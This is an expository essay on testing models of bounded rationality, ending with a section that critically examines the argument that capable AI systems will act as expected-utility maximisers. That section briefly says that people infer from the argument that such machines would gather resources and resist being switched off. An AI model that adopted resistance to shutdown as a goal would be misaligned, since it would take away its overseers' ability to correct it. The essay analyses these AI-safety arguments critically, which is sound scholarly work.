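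A different view is that people have a fixed capacity for attention, which takes no effort to use. If so, a person would already be as accurate as she could be for a €5 prize, and a larger prize could not improve her accuracy.

An earlier version of Caplin and Dean's paper (2014) reported simple experiments confirming that people adjusted to incentives. Dean and Neligh (2023), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested the theory in more detail. In two of their experiments, participants judged the number of coloured balls in a display or the number of correct equations, for different rewards. The changes in how much attention people paid fitted the general theory and counted against a fixed capacity for attention. But their choices did not fit entropy costs, under which learning whether a display has 49 or 51 red balls is no harder than learning whether it has 10 or 90, provided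 the two possibilities are equally likely in both cases. A more general formula fitted best, because it allows a more flexible response to incentives and makes some states harder to tell apart than others.

### Watching people search

As the first section showed, a satisficer's final choices can look exactly like a maximiser's, or follow any pattern if her search order changes. Testing whether someone is satisficing therefore requires evidence about the search itself.

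Caplin, Dean and Daniel Martin collected such evidence in an experiment published in 2011. Each option was a sum of money written as an arithmetic problem, so participants had to calculate its value. They could change their selection at any time during a round. They were paid for the option they had selected at a random moment, which gave them a reason to switch whenever they found a better one. Masatlioglu and colleagues explain that such data show both what a person would choose if she suddenly had to stop searching and what she chooses in the end.

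The record of provisional choices provides two tests. If the participant examines options one by one and remembers the best, each change should be to a larger sum. If she also has a fixed aspiration level, every sum she gives up for a better one must be below that level, because otherwise she would have stopped. Suppose that in one round she selects $8, moves to $13 and stops, although $20 was on the list. She evidently had not examined every option, so $13 must have met her aspiration level. In the next round she selects $15 and later moves to $17. She kept searching after finding $15, so $15 must have been below her aspiration level. No single level fits both rounds. An observer who saw only the final choices of $13 and $17 would have missed the inconsistency, since any level up to $13 would fit them.

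Most participants searched one option after another and stopped when they reached a satisfactory level. That level changed systematically with the task. This agrees with Simon's suggestion that aspirations adjust to circumstances, but it means the second test has empirical content only if the level stays the same across rounds of the same kind, or if the theorist says beforehand how it should change.

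The first test depends on knowing what the options are worth to the participant, which is easy when they are sums of money. If the options were dresses, a switch from one to another would show only that she preferred the second, although a series of switches that led back to the first dress would still be informative. For questions about attention, Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest other evidence, such as eye tracking or records of what people look at online.

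### Restricting the errors

Quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose well but make errors, fits any frequencies in a single game if the theorist may choose any noise. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, responded by stating directly how choice frequencies should depend on expected payoffs, with four conditions:

1. Every action has some chance of being the player's choice.
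2. The frequencies change smoothly with the payoffs.
3. Raising an action's payoff, with the others unchanged, makes it more frequent.
4. An action with a higher expected payoff is more frequent than one with a lower expected payoff.

Most of the restriction comes from the fourth condition. It excludes the player who takes the worse of two actions 90% of the time, but even fairly ordinary noise can violate it. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3, and each payoff has independent, bell-shaped noise with an average of zero. The noise has a variance of 10 for the first action and 0.01 for the other two. The player then takes the action worth 1 about a quarter of the time, because its noise sometimes lifts it above 3, but she almost never takes the action worth 2. Goeree and colleagues show that the condition always holds if swapping the noise terms between actions does not change their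 joint distribution. They knew of no systematic evidence that people violate the condition.

They illustrate the restrictions with a version of matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins match, and the other player wins if they don't. Each win is worth 1 and each loss −1, except that the matcher gets 9 when both coins show heads. The matcher therefore does better by choosing heads whenever the other player shows heads more than one-sixth of the time.

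Under the theory, the matcher must show heads at least half the time. If he showed heads less often, the other player would do better with heads and so would show them more than half the time. Heads would then be the matcher's better choice too, so he would show them more than half the time, which is a contradiction. The other player must show heads between one-sixth and one-half of the time. Together, these ranges cover only 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 of all possible pairs of frequencies. If the matcher's prize for two heads is 1 instead of 9, the theory allows only one outcome, in which both players show heads half the time.

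The theory also differs from Nash equilibrium in what it predicts when the matcher's prize rises. In a Nash equilibrium he still shows heads exactly half the time, because otherwise the other player would have a clear best reply. Under the four conditions, he must show heads more often. Goeree and colleagues cite several laboratory experiments in which people did so. These results support their version of the theory much more strongly than a close fit in one game would, because the opposite result would have refuted it.

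The restrictions become tighter as the number of actions grows. If one person chooses among J actions with different known payoffs, the choice frequencies can be ranked in J! orders. The fourth condition permits only one of these orders, so it allows half of the possible frequencies with two actions, one-sixth with three and one in 120 with five. *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and colleagues, 2019) uses this condition alone to prove a similar result for games, where the share of outcomes allowed shrinks towards zero at factorial speed.

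Another way to test noisy choice is to leave the shape of the noise open but require it to stay the same from game to game, as Haile and colleagues had proposed. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, developed such a test. Let uⱼ be an action's expected payoff in one game and pⱼ its frequency, and let uⱼ′ and pⱼ′ be the same quantities in another game. The sum over all actions of

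(pⱼ′ − pⱼ) × (uⱼ′ − uⱼ)

must be at least zero, and a similar inequality must hold for any longer circle of games. The reason is the same as for information costs. In each game, the player's way of responding to her noise must do at least as well as the one she uses in the other game. Adding the two comparisons cancels the noise and leaves only payoffs and frequencies. Suppose a player takes an action 60% of the time when it is worse than the alternative by 2, and 70% of the time when it is worse by 4. No noise that stays the same could explain this.

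Melo and colleagues applied the test to laboratory data from a series of games like matching pennies. They rejected the theory for the pooled data, but failed to reject it for more than half of the individual participants. Pooling people with different noise can't fully explain the rejection if the participants faced the same expected payoffs, because averaging frequencies that each satisfy the inequalities gives frequencies that satisfy them too. More likely, some participants violated the theory. The individual results also support the theory less than they may seem to, because one person's choices provide much less data and only large violations would show up.

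A defender could still blame the assumption that noise stays the same. Goeree and colleagues mention an experiment in which payoffs rose from several dollars to several hundred without people's choices becoming less variable, which suggests that errors can grow with the stakes. They propose a formula in which multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change how often people choose each option. A theorist who adopted it before seeing the data would be making another testable claim, because adding the same amount to every payoff should then change these frequencies, whereas it should not if noise is fixed.

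## Resource-rational models and the choice of limits after the fact

The economists in the last section wrote down a limit and then worked out which choices would refute it. Psychologists more often start from a familiar mistake and look for a limit that would make it sensible. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turned this into a general method. They assume that people make the best use of limited time and mental resources, and work out from this how people think. Researchers have used such models to study memory, attention and language, and Bai, Jin and colleagues (2026) use one to study reading in *Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour*. Whether these models rule anything out depends largely on what a researcher may change when a model fails.

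### The method in five steps

A resource-rational analysis goes as follows:

1. Describe the problem that some part of the mind has to solve, and the ideal solution.
2. Assume a set of basic operations that the mind can perform, a cost for each in time or effort, and a value for being more accurate.
3. Work out which feasible strategy strikes the best balance between accuracy and cost.
4. Compare the predictions of that strategy with what people do.
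5. If they differ, revise the problem or the limits and start again, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

The third step uses a formula. If H is the set of strategies that the brain can carry out, the best strategy is the h in H that maximises

E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of using h].

Here u is the value of the judgement or decision that the strategy produces, and E is the average over everything that might happen. The cost term covers the time and mental resources that the strategy takes away from other decisions. If every strategy were feasible and the cost term were zero, this would be ordinary expected-utility maximisation.

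Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution and learning have mostly solved this problem already, so a person can apply the strategy she has. Otherwise she would have to spend time working out how long to think. But a strategy that evolution selected may suit past environments better than present ones. Evolution is also unlikely to correct beliefs that hardly affect anyone's decisions, such as beliefs about astronomy. The theorist therefore has to choose an environment as well as a set of limits.

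### How far to move from a first guess

In a well-known experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on. When they then asked people to estimate the percentage, those who had seen a higher number gave higher estimates. Psychologists call the starting number an anchor, and the usual explanation is that people adjust away from it but stop too soon. In *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder (2017) asks whether stopping early could be the best use of one's time.

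In this model, a person starts at the anchor and considers small random changes to her estimate. She always accepts a change that makes the estimate more plausible given what she knows, and sometimes accepts one that makes it less plausible. After enough steps the anchor no longer matters. On average, each step removes roughly the same proportion of the remaining bias, so later steps achieve less than earlier ones but take just as long. Leaving out the randomness, she should choose the number of steps t that minimises

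c × D × rᵗ + γ × t,

where D is the distance from the anchor to the right answer, r the share of the distance that remains after each step, c the cost of each unit of error and γ the cost of each step.

Suppose someone is estimating the boiling point of water on Mount Everest in degrees Celsius. She starts from 100, and everything she knows about air pressure points to 68. Each step halves the remaining distance to 68. She loses 1 point per degree of error and 3 points per step.

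| Steps | Estimate | Cost of error | Cost of time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| 1 | 84 | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| 2 | 76 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 3 | 72 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| 4 | 70 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 5 | 69 | 1 | 15 | 16 |

She should stop after three steps and answer 72, although that answer is still biased towards the anchor. If each step cost 6 points, she should stop after two and answer 76. If instead each degree of error cost 2 points, she should take four steps and answer 70. Doubling both costs would not change when she should stop. In the simulations in *Pause before action*, the total benefit likewise rises to a peak and then falls when thinking has a cost, but it never falls when thinking has none.

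Once the costs are fixed, this simplified model allows exactly one answer. But a theorist who chooses the cost of time after hearing the answer can explain any estimate in the table. The second step reduces the error by 8 points and the third by 4, so any cost between 4 and 8 points per step makes 76 the best answer. If the cost is above 16, the best answer is 100, given without thinking. The model still excludes answers such as 60 or 110, which don't lie between the anchor and the right answer.

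The model becomes more restrictive when the same person answers a second question. Lieder assumes that a person uses the number of steps that works best on average across the questions she meets. If she answered 76 to the first question, she took two steps and covered three-quarters of the distance. If her next anchor is 64 degrees too high, she should end up 16 degrees too high. In a different version, she knows how far her anchor is from the correct answer and chooses the number of steps afresh each time. She should then take three steps and end up 8 degrees too high. A theorist who hadn't committed to one version before seeing her answer could explain either result.

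Lieder shows that the model can account for ten findings from earlier experiments on anchoring. Explaining ten findings with one model is harder than explaining each with a separate story, but the model's designers already knew the results of those experiments.

### Setting the costs in advance

Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, ran two new experiments in which they set the penalties for time and error themselves. Participants predicted when a commuter would get on a bus, given his arrival time at the stop, the timetable and some examples of past departures. Each prediction was worth 100 points minus any penalties. In some rounds they lost 30 points for every second they took, and in others there was no time penalty. The penalty for errors was likewise either 10 points per unit or zero. After excluding people who had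 misunderstood the task, the researchers analysed data from 24 participants in the first experiment, who started from their own first guesses, and 43 in the second, where a question suggested a starting point.

The table gives the average share of the distance from the starting point to the correct answer that people covered.

| Costs | Own starting point | Suggested starting point |
|---|---|---|
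| Time free, errors free | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Time free, errors costly | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time costly, errors free | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Time costly, errors costly | 42.5% | 32.0% |

As the model predicts, people adjusted less when time was costly and more when errors were costly. The opposite result would have counted against the model. However, almost any theory in which people try harder when effort benefits them more makes the same prediction, including the general theory of costly information that Caplin and Dean test. Lieder and colleagues also point out that they used only two levels of each cost, so they can't tell whether people vary their effort gradually or switch between a fast and a slow way of estimating.

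The size of the adjustments fits the model less well than their direction does. When people lost points for taking time but not for errors, anyone who cared only about points should have clicked immediately, without thinking about the bus. People still moved about a fifth or a quarter of the way towards the correct answer. They may have liked being right, or estimated carefully out of habit, and a theorist could add either assumption to the model afterwards. People's failure to move the whole way in the other rounds is less informative, because bus delays were partly random and even a perfect forecaster would have made predictions that were less extreme than the actual delays.

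Lieder and Griffiths describe a more surprising prediction. In one task, people choose between bets whose payoffs are hidden, and can click to uncover each payoff. A computer program that searches for the best strategies found one that nobody had described before, in which the chooser looks only at what each bet pays in the most likely outcome and takes the first bet that pays enough. This strategy is best when the stakes are low and one outcome is much more likely than the others. A follow-up experiment found that people use it, specifically in the problems for which it is best. This is good evidence for the model, because the model predicted both a new strategy and the conditions under which people would use it.

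Other comparisons have found that people fall short of the best strategy. In a common experiment, participants judge whether more dots are moving left or right, and try to earn as many points per second as possible. They gather more evidence before answering than they would under the best strategy. In a study of planning, people achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between good decisions and time spent, but matched the best strategy only about 55% of the time. So the claim that people are resource-rational can fail when the costs are fixed. Most objections to the method concern what researchers do after such a failure.

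### Trying limits until one fits

The psychologist Dobromir Rahnev agrees that limits matter. For example, people sprint 60 metres but jog 1,000. But he objects that the fifth step lets a researcher try different limits and mental architectures until some combination fits. Since finding one isn't very hard for most laboratory tasks, a good fit is no evidence that people are rational.

One of Rahnev's examples is that people often give too little weight to probabilities they have been told. Suppose a woman learns that a gamble has a 90% chance of paying €100, and she values it at €70. If she treats every euro as equally valuable, she might perceive the 90% as 70% and value the gamble correctly given that perception, or she might perceive it as 80% and undervalue the gamble. Both explanations fit her answer, but only the first makes her resource-rational. Rahnev therefore wants researchers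 to determine in advance how each person misperceives probabilities. More generally, he argues that claims about human rationality require models with no free parameters, and he notes that very few papers use them.

A researcher could meet this demand without knowing every parameter at the start. She could estimate the misperception from one set of gambles, keep it fixed, and predict the answers to another set. This would show whether the estimate also fits the second set, but the two explanations might still predict the same answers. To tell them apart, she needs a task that depends on perception but not on valuation. For instance, she could ask how often the gamble would pay in 100 tries. An answer of 90 would count against the first explanation.

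Rahnev has two further doubts. Laboratory tasks are far simpler than ordinary life, so choosing well in them doesn't show that people choose well elsewhere. And nobody can work out the truly best strategy, because that would require describing every environment that shaped a person's mind, including those her ancestors lived in.

Bates, Sims and Jacobs (2020), in *The importance of constraints on constraints*, complain that the method "fails to constrain what counts as a constraint". The limit is time in models of decisions, storage in models of memory, the number of variables in models of reasoning, and effort in models of language. A theorist who can introduce a new kind of limit for each subject can explain each mistake separately. Bates and colleagues propose always using the same kind of limit, the amount of information the mind can carry. They compare remembering a picture to sending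 a message to one's future self. As capacity shrinks, the message loses fine details, until it may preserve only that a boy was eating an apple. The best use of any given capacity can then be calculated with an established branch of engineering mathematics.

This proposal would rule out many explanations, but it leaves the size of the capacity open, so a theorist who estimated a different capacity for every task would still have a lot of freedom. A capacity estimated from memory for pictures would be much more impressive if it also predicted errors in another task that relies on the same store.

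Lieder and Griffiths accept much of this criticism. They call resource rationality "a methodological device" for turning assumptions about the mind into precise models, and agree with Rahnev that its successes can show only that it is useful, not that people are rational. They don't want to restrict researchers to one kind of limit, because running out of time is different from running out of memory. They want evidence for each limit, such as measurements of how fast someone thinks or how quickly neurons can fire. If no measurement is available, researchers have to estimate the limit from behaviour, and should then judge the model by whether it predicts phenomena it wasn't designed to explain. Lieder and Griffiths concede that uncertainty about people's limits can make the models hard to falsify in practice.

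This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it doesn't support their stronger remark that people's ways of deciding seem "surprisingly resource-rational". That is a claim about people, so it needs evidence that the assumed limits are the limits people actually have.

The clearest evidence would come from measuring a limit in one task and using it to predict behaviour in another. Lieder and Griffiths cite a study by Andrew Howes and colleagues that at least takes this form. It predicts how many items someone will choose to memorise from their working memory capacity, the penalty for misremembering, and the time it takes to look up a forgotten item. If a separate test shows that one person can hold four items and another seven, the theorist can say in advance how their choices should differ.

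Such a test has to measure the limit itself. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* studies games in which a player has to work out which object a speaker means. Earlier research had found that performance in these games correlates with scores on Raven's Matrices, a test of abstract reasoning. The correlation may come from persistence, meaning how long a person is willing to search for a sensible interpretation, rather than from reasoning ability. An experiment partly confirmed this. A researcher who had used the Raven's score as a fixed limit on reasoning could therefore have predicted people's behaviour quite well for the wrong reason. Lieder and Griffiths say that a good test should isolate the ability in question and make sure that people are trying as hard as they can.

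### Making every agent resource-rational by definition

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis*, responds differently. He accepts that calling people resource-rational rules nothing out. He defines a constraint as any psychological factor that makes someone do worse at a given task in a given environment. If a person falls short of the ideal, some constraint must be responsible, and she is doing her best given that constraint. Every agent is therefore resource-rational by definition, and the question is which constraints each agent is subject to.

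A failed prediction then always counts against the list of constraints, so it is at least clear which part of the theory an experiment can test. Popper also wanted to protect rationality and revise the rest of the model, but he thought his rationality principle was false, whereas Fleig-Goldstein's is true by definition.

Fleig-Goldstein illustrates this with four hypotheses about how people use past examples to judge whether a new object has some property.

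| Hypothesis | Constraint it adds | Best strategy that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person can't perceive every relevant fact | Calculate the probabilities exactly |
| 2 | Her memory is finite | Approximate the calculation as well as memory allows |
| 3 | She has limited energy for imagining possible cases | Approximate it using fewer imagined cases |
| 4 | She imagines fewer cases than her energy allows | Make do with a still rougher approximation |

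Each hypothesis keeps all the constraints of the ones above it. The last adds a tendency to leave available resources unused. Most people would call that a mistake, but the definition is broad enough for Fleig-Goldstein to count it as a constraint.

He argues that researchers should start with the first hypothesis and add a constraint only when people's behaviour forces them to. His argument comes from formal learning theory, which studies methods of inquiry that are sure to reach the truth eventually. Suppose someone wants to know whether all ravens are black. If she answers "yes" until she sees a raven of another colour and "no" from then on, she will end up with the right answer either way. Someone who always answers "no" will be wrong forever if all ravens are black, because no number of black ravens can refute that answer.

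The first two hypotheses are related in the same way. If the first is true, the person will calculate correctly however complicated the problem becomes. Every success also fits the second hypothesis, since her memory might fail on the next, harder problem, so no evidence would ever refute the second hypothesis even though it would be false. If the second is true, some problem will eventually exceed her memory, and her errors will refute the first. The same reasoning applies to the second and third hypotheses, and to the third and fourth. A hypothesis that places fewer constraints on the person fits fewer possible observations, so it is easier to refute.

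A researcher who always accepts the shortest list of limits that fits the evidence will therefore eventually reach the true hypothesis, as long as it is among those being considered, and will never abandon it afterwards. Suppose a less patient researcher adopts the third hypothesis before seeing any evidence that energy is limited. If the second is true and she never gives up the third, she will never discover this. If she gives up the third after a long run of evidence that fits the second, the third may still be true, and she would have to return to it when later evidence ruled out the second.

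The argument shows only that a patient researcher will eventually succeed. It doesn't show how long this will take or that people with few constraints are more common than people with many.

### When fewer limits are easier to refute

The argument requires the lists of constraints to be nested, with each containing everything in the one before. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a person with limited memory and a person with limited energy can't be ordered in this way. Many disputes about why people make mistakes involve explanations that can't be ordered either. In one explanation of the gamble example, the woman misperceives the probability as 70%. In the other, she misperceives it less but then undervalues the gamble. Neither explanation simply adds a constraint to the other, so a researcher can't use the argument to decide which to try first.

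The argument also depends on leaving the size of each limit open, so nesting isn't sufficient either. The second hypothesis fits every success only because it leaves open how much the person can remember. If it limited her to eight examples, then using nine successfully would refute it. Similarly, letting the agent with three options overlook some unspecified option on the full menu doubles the number of choice functions that the thesis allows, but specifying that it always overlooks c changes which ones are allowed without increasing their number. Fleig-Goldstein's argument is therefore a good reason to prefer a hypothesis with no limit to one with a vague limit, but not to one with a precise, measured limit.

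He also assumes that researchers can keep collecting evidence without losing the chance to collect other evidence. This is often false for a single person. Once she has learned a list of words one way, researchers can't find out how she would have learned it another way if it were new to her. Fleig-Goldstein proposes using new participants and studying features that people share. But then the argument no longer covers limits that differ between people, which are the ones Rahnev wanted researchers to determine for each participant.

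Finally, a researcher has to say what the constraint is. Fleig-Goldstein insists that it has to be the conditions under which the person fails, because treating the failure itself as the constraint would leave the theory empty. Suppose someone can recall lists of seven words but not a list of eight. Saying that she couldn't recall that list only repeats the observation, but saying that she fails with lists of more than seven words predicts how she will do on the next list.

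But a theorist can also describe the conditions too narrowly. If she recalls eight words on Tuesday, he can say that her limit applies only to lists she hears on a Monday. This is the same problem as redescribing slices of cake until every choice is consistent. Fleig-Goldstein gives no rule for how broad the conditions should be, but he does require that they reliably reflect something about the person's mind, which the day of the week probably doesn't. The theorist can avoid this problem by stating the conditions before she hears the next list. If he has said that she fails with eight unrelated words on any day of the week, her success on Tuesday refutes his claim about her memory, though by definition she was doing her best on both days.

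## The argument that capable machines will act as expected-utility maximisers

The tests so far depend on knowing something about the agent, such as what it notices or how much it can remember. Some people who write about the dangers of AI have tried to predict what very capable machines will do while knowing almost nothing about them, by asking which mistakes such machines would stop making. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro put forward an argument of this kind in 2007. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it in several essays, including *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In outline:

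1. An agent that doesn't act as an expected-utility maximiser will accept some series of choices that leaves it with a sure loss.
2. Very capable machines will avoid sure losses.
3. So very capable machines will act as if they were maximising expected utility.

The conclusion is only about behaviour, but people often infer from it that such a machine would pursue its goals single-mindedly, gather resources and resist attempts to switch it off.

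### How incoherent preferences lead to losses

An agent is coherent if one utility function and one set of probabilities can represent its choices and beliefs. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with a sure loss. Yudkowsky imagines a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza when a trader arrives with three offers.

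| Offer | Slice afterwards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Swap mushroom for pineapple, for one cent | Pineapple | 1 cent |
| Swap pineapple for onion, free | Onion | 1 cent |
| Swap onion for mushroom, free | Mushroom | 1 cent |

The diner liked every swap, but now has the original slice and one cent less. If each swap cost a cent, a thousand rounds of three swaps would cost $30. In Omohundro's version, someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. Any of the six strict rankings of the toppings would have prevented the diner's loss, so the argument doesn't imply that one topping is better than another.

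This pump works only on someone who considers each offer without looking ahead. A diner who knew all three offers in advance could work out that accepting onion would lead to swapping it for mushroom, which the diner likes less than pineapple. So this diner would pay the cent for pineapple and then refuse onion. Philosophers have designed other pumps that work on people who look ahead, but these need further assumptions.

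Yudkowsky extends the argument from rankings to quantities. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with. Her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least four apples to her, and her second only if it is worth at most two.

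Beliefs can cause sure losses too. Someone who believes a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads and 70 cents for one worth $1 on tails. Together the tickets cost $1.30 and always pay $1.

People often cite the von Neumann and Morgenstern theorem, from the first section, as the general result behind these examples. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) counts completeness and transitivity separately, giving the theorem four conditions: completeness (the agent can compare any two gambles), transitivity (its preferences never run in a circle), independence, and continuity (small changes in probability don't abruptly reverse its preferences). But the theorem isn't about losses, so premise 1 requires a separate argument that breaking each condition leads to a sure loss.

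### Mistakes too subtle for people to find

Real machines can't meet these conditions perfectly, because finding the best choice in a complicated problem can take more computing power than anyone has. Yudkowsky accepts this. The strongest form of the argument is his reply that if a powerful machine goes in circles because the circle is too hard to detect, "we won't see that either with our tiny human brains".

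Suppose a machine plans the routes of a thousand delivery vans. Its plan almost certainly wastes some fuel. But if a person could find the waste with a short calculation, the machine or the engineers who trained it could too, and they would already have removed it. Nobody can identify the waste that remains, so the machine looks to us like a maximiser although it isn't one.

In this form, the argument is a claim about bounded rationality, with the limit set by comparison with people. It predicts that nobody will be able to name in advance a choice the machine will make incoherently, so one correct forecast of such a choice would count against it. The prediction could well fail for a machine that is excellent at most things but has an odd blind spot, because people can find blind spots by trial and error without following the machine's calculations. Yudkowsky allows that a powerful machine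 might not yet be optimised enough for the claim to hold. That is reasonable, but it excuses any failure unless someone says beforehand how much optimisation is enough.

Levine gives two reasons to expect machines to become more coherent. First, agents that pay for trades that lead back to what they started with end up poorer, so competition may favour agents that are well described as maximising something, even if nobody designed them that way. Second, reinforcement learning, the main method of training AI agents, scores their actions with a numerical reward. Levine warns that a trained agent often doesn't adopt that reward as its goal, especially in situations that differ from its training.

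### A robot that only twitches

Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objected that the conclusion is true of everything. Take a robot whose motors are wired to a random number generator, so that all it does is twitch. Let h\* be the complete history of the world that results, and define

U(h) = 1 if h = h\*, and U(h) = 0 for every other history.

Suppose a robot runs for three seconds and twitches left or right in each, so that there are eight possible sequences. If it goes left, right, right, it achieves the highest possible utility under a function that gives 1 to that sequence and 0 to the other seven. If it had gone left three times, another function would have fitted just as well. Treating each whole sequence as a separate outcome is the most extreme version of treating "the medium slice from a plate of three" as an outcome of its own.

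Shah's own construction applies to an agent's whole policy, which specifies what it would do after any history. It gives one point whenever the agent takes the action its policy prescribes, and zero otherwise. The agent then scores a point at every step, so no other policy can score higher.

Nothing in the construction gives the robot a goal of twitching as much as possible, so we can't infer that it will protect itself in order to keep twitching. If it breaks down after two seconds, the history that includes the breakdown gets the value 1. The utility function describes what happened and can't be used to predict what will happen next. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that an argument that excludes no behaviour can't exclude behaviour without goals. Shah doesn't infer that capable machines will be harmless. He thinks people may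 well build machines that pursue goals, but that this claim would need its own argument.

The usual reply is to restrict what the utility function may depend on. *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024) assigns value only to the state of the world at some final time, so a twitch has no value unless it affects that state. Suppose a robot on its last step can finish either charged or uncharged, in otherwise identical states. If it finishes charged when it comes from the left and uncharged when it comes from the right, no function that values the two final states differently fits both choices. But a function that values them equally fits both, and if every final state has the same value, every policy is optimal. The theorist therefore also has to specify something the robot values, such as having more charge.

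The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern doesn't support such a restriction, because its outcomes can be whatever the theorist chooses, including whole histories. Yudkowsky defends the restriction by arguing that almost any training process that grades results will give low scores to a machine that goes round in circles, so a preference for circular histories wouldn't survive training. AI Impacts likewise replied to Shah, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), that coherence creates pressure towards goal-directed behaviour even if it doesn't logically rule out other behaviour.

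This is a good reason to expect fewer circles in the tasks a machine trains on, but it depends on what developers choose to reward. A class of teenagers playing a pretend stock market might not care about fake money and only want the prices to show their favourite numbers. They would then pass up many easy profits. They might soon run out of fake money, leaving consistent traders to set most of the prices, but they would have lost nothing they cared about. Whether a series of trades is a loss depends on the trader's goals, so we can't learn those goals from premise 2.

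### Whether coherence has a clear meaning over time

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, made a related objection in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). The theorem concerns preferences at a single moment between gambles whose outcomes are mutually exclusive. Most of these preferences are hypothetical, since an agent that has received one outcome can't then receive another. Yudkowsky's conclusion is about a machine's observable behaviour over time, and coherence still has to be defined for that case.

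Ngo considers defining an agent's preferences over states, which are snapshots of the world at an instant, or over trajectories, which are complete courses of events. Suppose a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If preferences are over states, the traveller has paid $150 to end up where they started. If preferences are over trajectories, the traveller may like round trips, and no sequence of actions is incoherent.

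Yudkowsky evidently needs preferences to be over states of the world, but this excludes some sensible goals. An author might want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world at any one time doesn't show whether she has succeeded, because records of earlier readers may be lost or false. A musician who wants to play a whole song wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest. Many moral rules also concern how someone acts, not just the state of the world afterwards.

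Even if preferences are defined over states, the traveller's choices may not be circular, because the person who returns to San Francisco is older and remembers the trip, so the final state differs from the first. We normally ignore such details. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call that inconsistent, although only the second offer leads to having an ice cream and remembering a refusal. But no theorem rules out a machine having strong preferences about that difference. Ngo concludes that the claim has content only if people sort outcomes by the features that matter to them, and that it would be better to ask directly whether machines will be goal-directed. He later added that he was no longer confident in his two definitions, but still stood by the general point.

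One published reply proposes treating two histories as the same outcome unless some process that shapes machines, such as a training method or a market, is likely to distinguish them. No such process is likely to distinguish one exact sequence of twitches from another, so the proposal rules out a utility function that singles out one sequence. The twitching robot then no longer counts so easily as an expected-utility maximiser. The proposal also works for the example of the author's book, because a publisher could reward a machine for finding a reader every year. Ngo answered that the argument would then rest on facts about which goals machines are likely to have, and that coherence adds little to those facts.

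Coherence may add more than he allows. If a company trains a delivery robot to care only about parcels and fuel, we can ignore sunburn and memories, and coherence rules out burning fuel to bring a parcel back to where it started. Deriving this prediction requires assuming that the robot pursues its goals consistently, as well as knowing what they are. But the company still has to supply the list of goals, and the original argument was attractive because it seemed not to need one. Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the wider dispute in 2021.

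### Agents with gaps in their preferences

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed premise 1. He argued that no theorem shows that agents must either maximise expected utility or risk a sure loss. The theorems people cite, he said, either aren't about losses or assume completeness.

An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. Someone offered two pots containing the same amount of money is indifferent between them, and will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none if a dollar comes with the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because if the egg and the album had the same utility, the person would have to prefer the egg with a dollar to the album.

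A trader can try to exploit the gap. Suppose the agent holds the egg and a dollar. The trader offers the album for both, and the agent may accept because it has no preference. The trader then offers the egg alone for the album, and the agent may accept again, which leaves it a dollar poorer. But the agent could have refused either trade, and Thornley suggests a rule that prevents the loss: the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After the first trade, an agent following this rule keeps the album, because it has already turned down the egg with the dollar, which it prefers to the egg alone.

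Following the rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can reason backwards from the last one. Suppose it turned down A to reach a choice between B and C. The rule would make the agent act against its preferences if it excluded B for being worse than A and left only C, which the agent likes less than B. But then C would also be worse than A, and the agent, knowing that both later options were worse, would have kept A.

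Yudkowsky replied that if an agent has no preference between two goods, a trader can swap them in whichever direction completes the money pump, since the agent won't object. But an agent that follows Thornley's rule objects to exactly the swap that would cause the loss. Yudkowsky also asked for a concrete example of an incoherent agent that steers events powerfully and still avoids losses. He said a rock would not count, because it avoids losses only by having no preferences. Thornley answered that one can describe a rock as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete.

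Such a case is easier to construct with machines than with people, because an experimenter can start two identical copies. Suppose one copy chooses between the egg with a dollar and the album, and takes the album. The other chooses between the album and the egg alone, and takes the egg. If a dollar always makes the egg better, no utility function fits both choices, yet neither copy has broken the rule or lost anything by its own preferences. But their owner now has an egg and an album, and would have had a dollar as well if both copies had chosen differently. An owner who pools what her machines collect therefore has a reason to train such gaps away.

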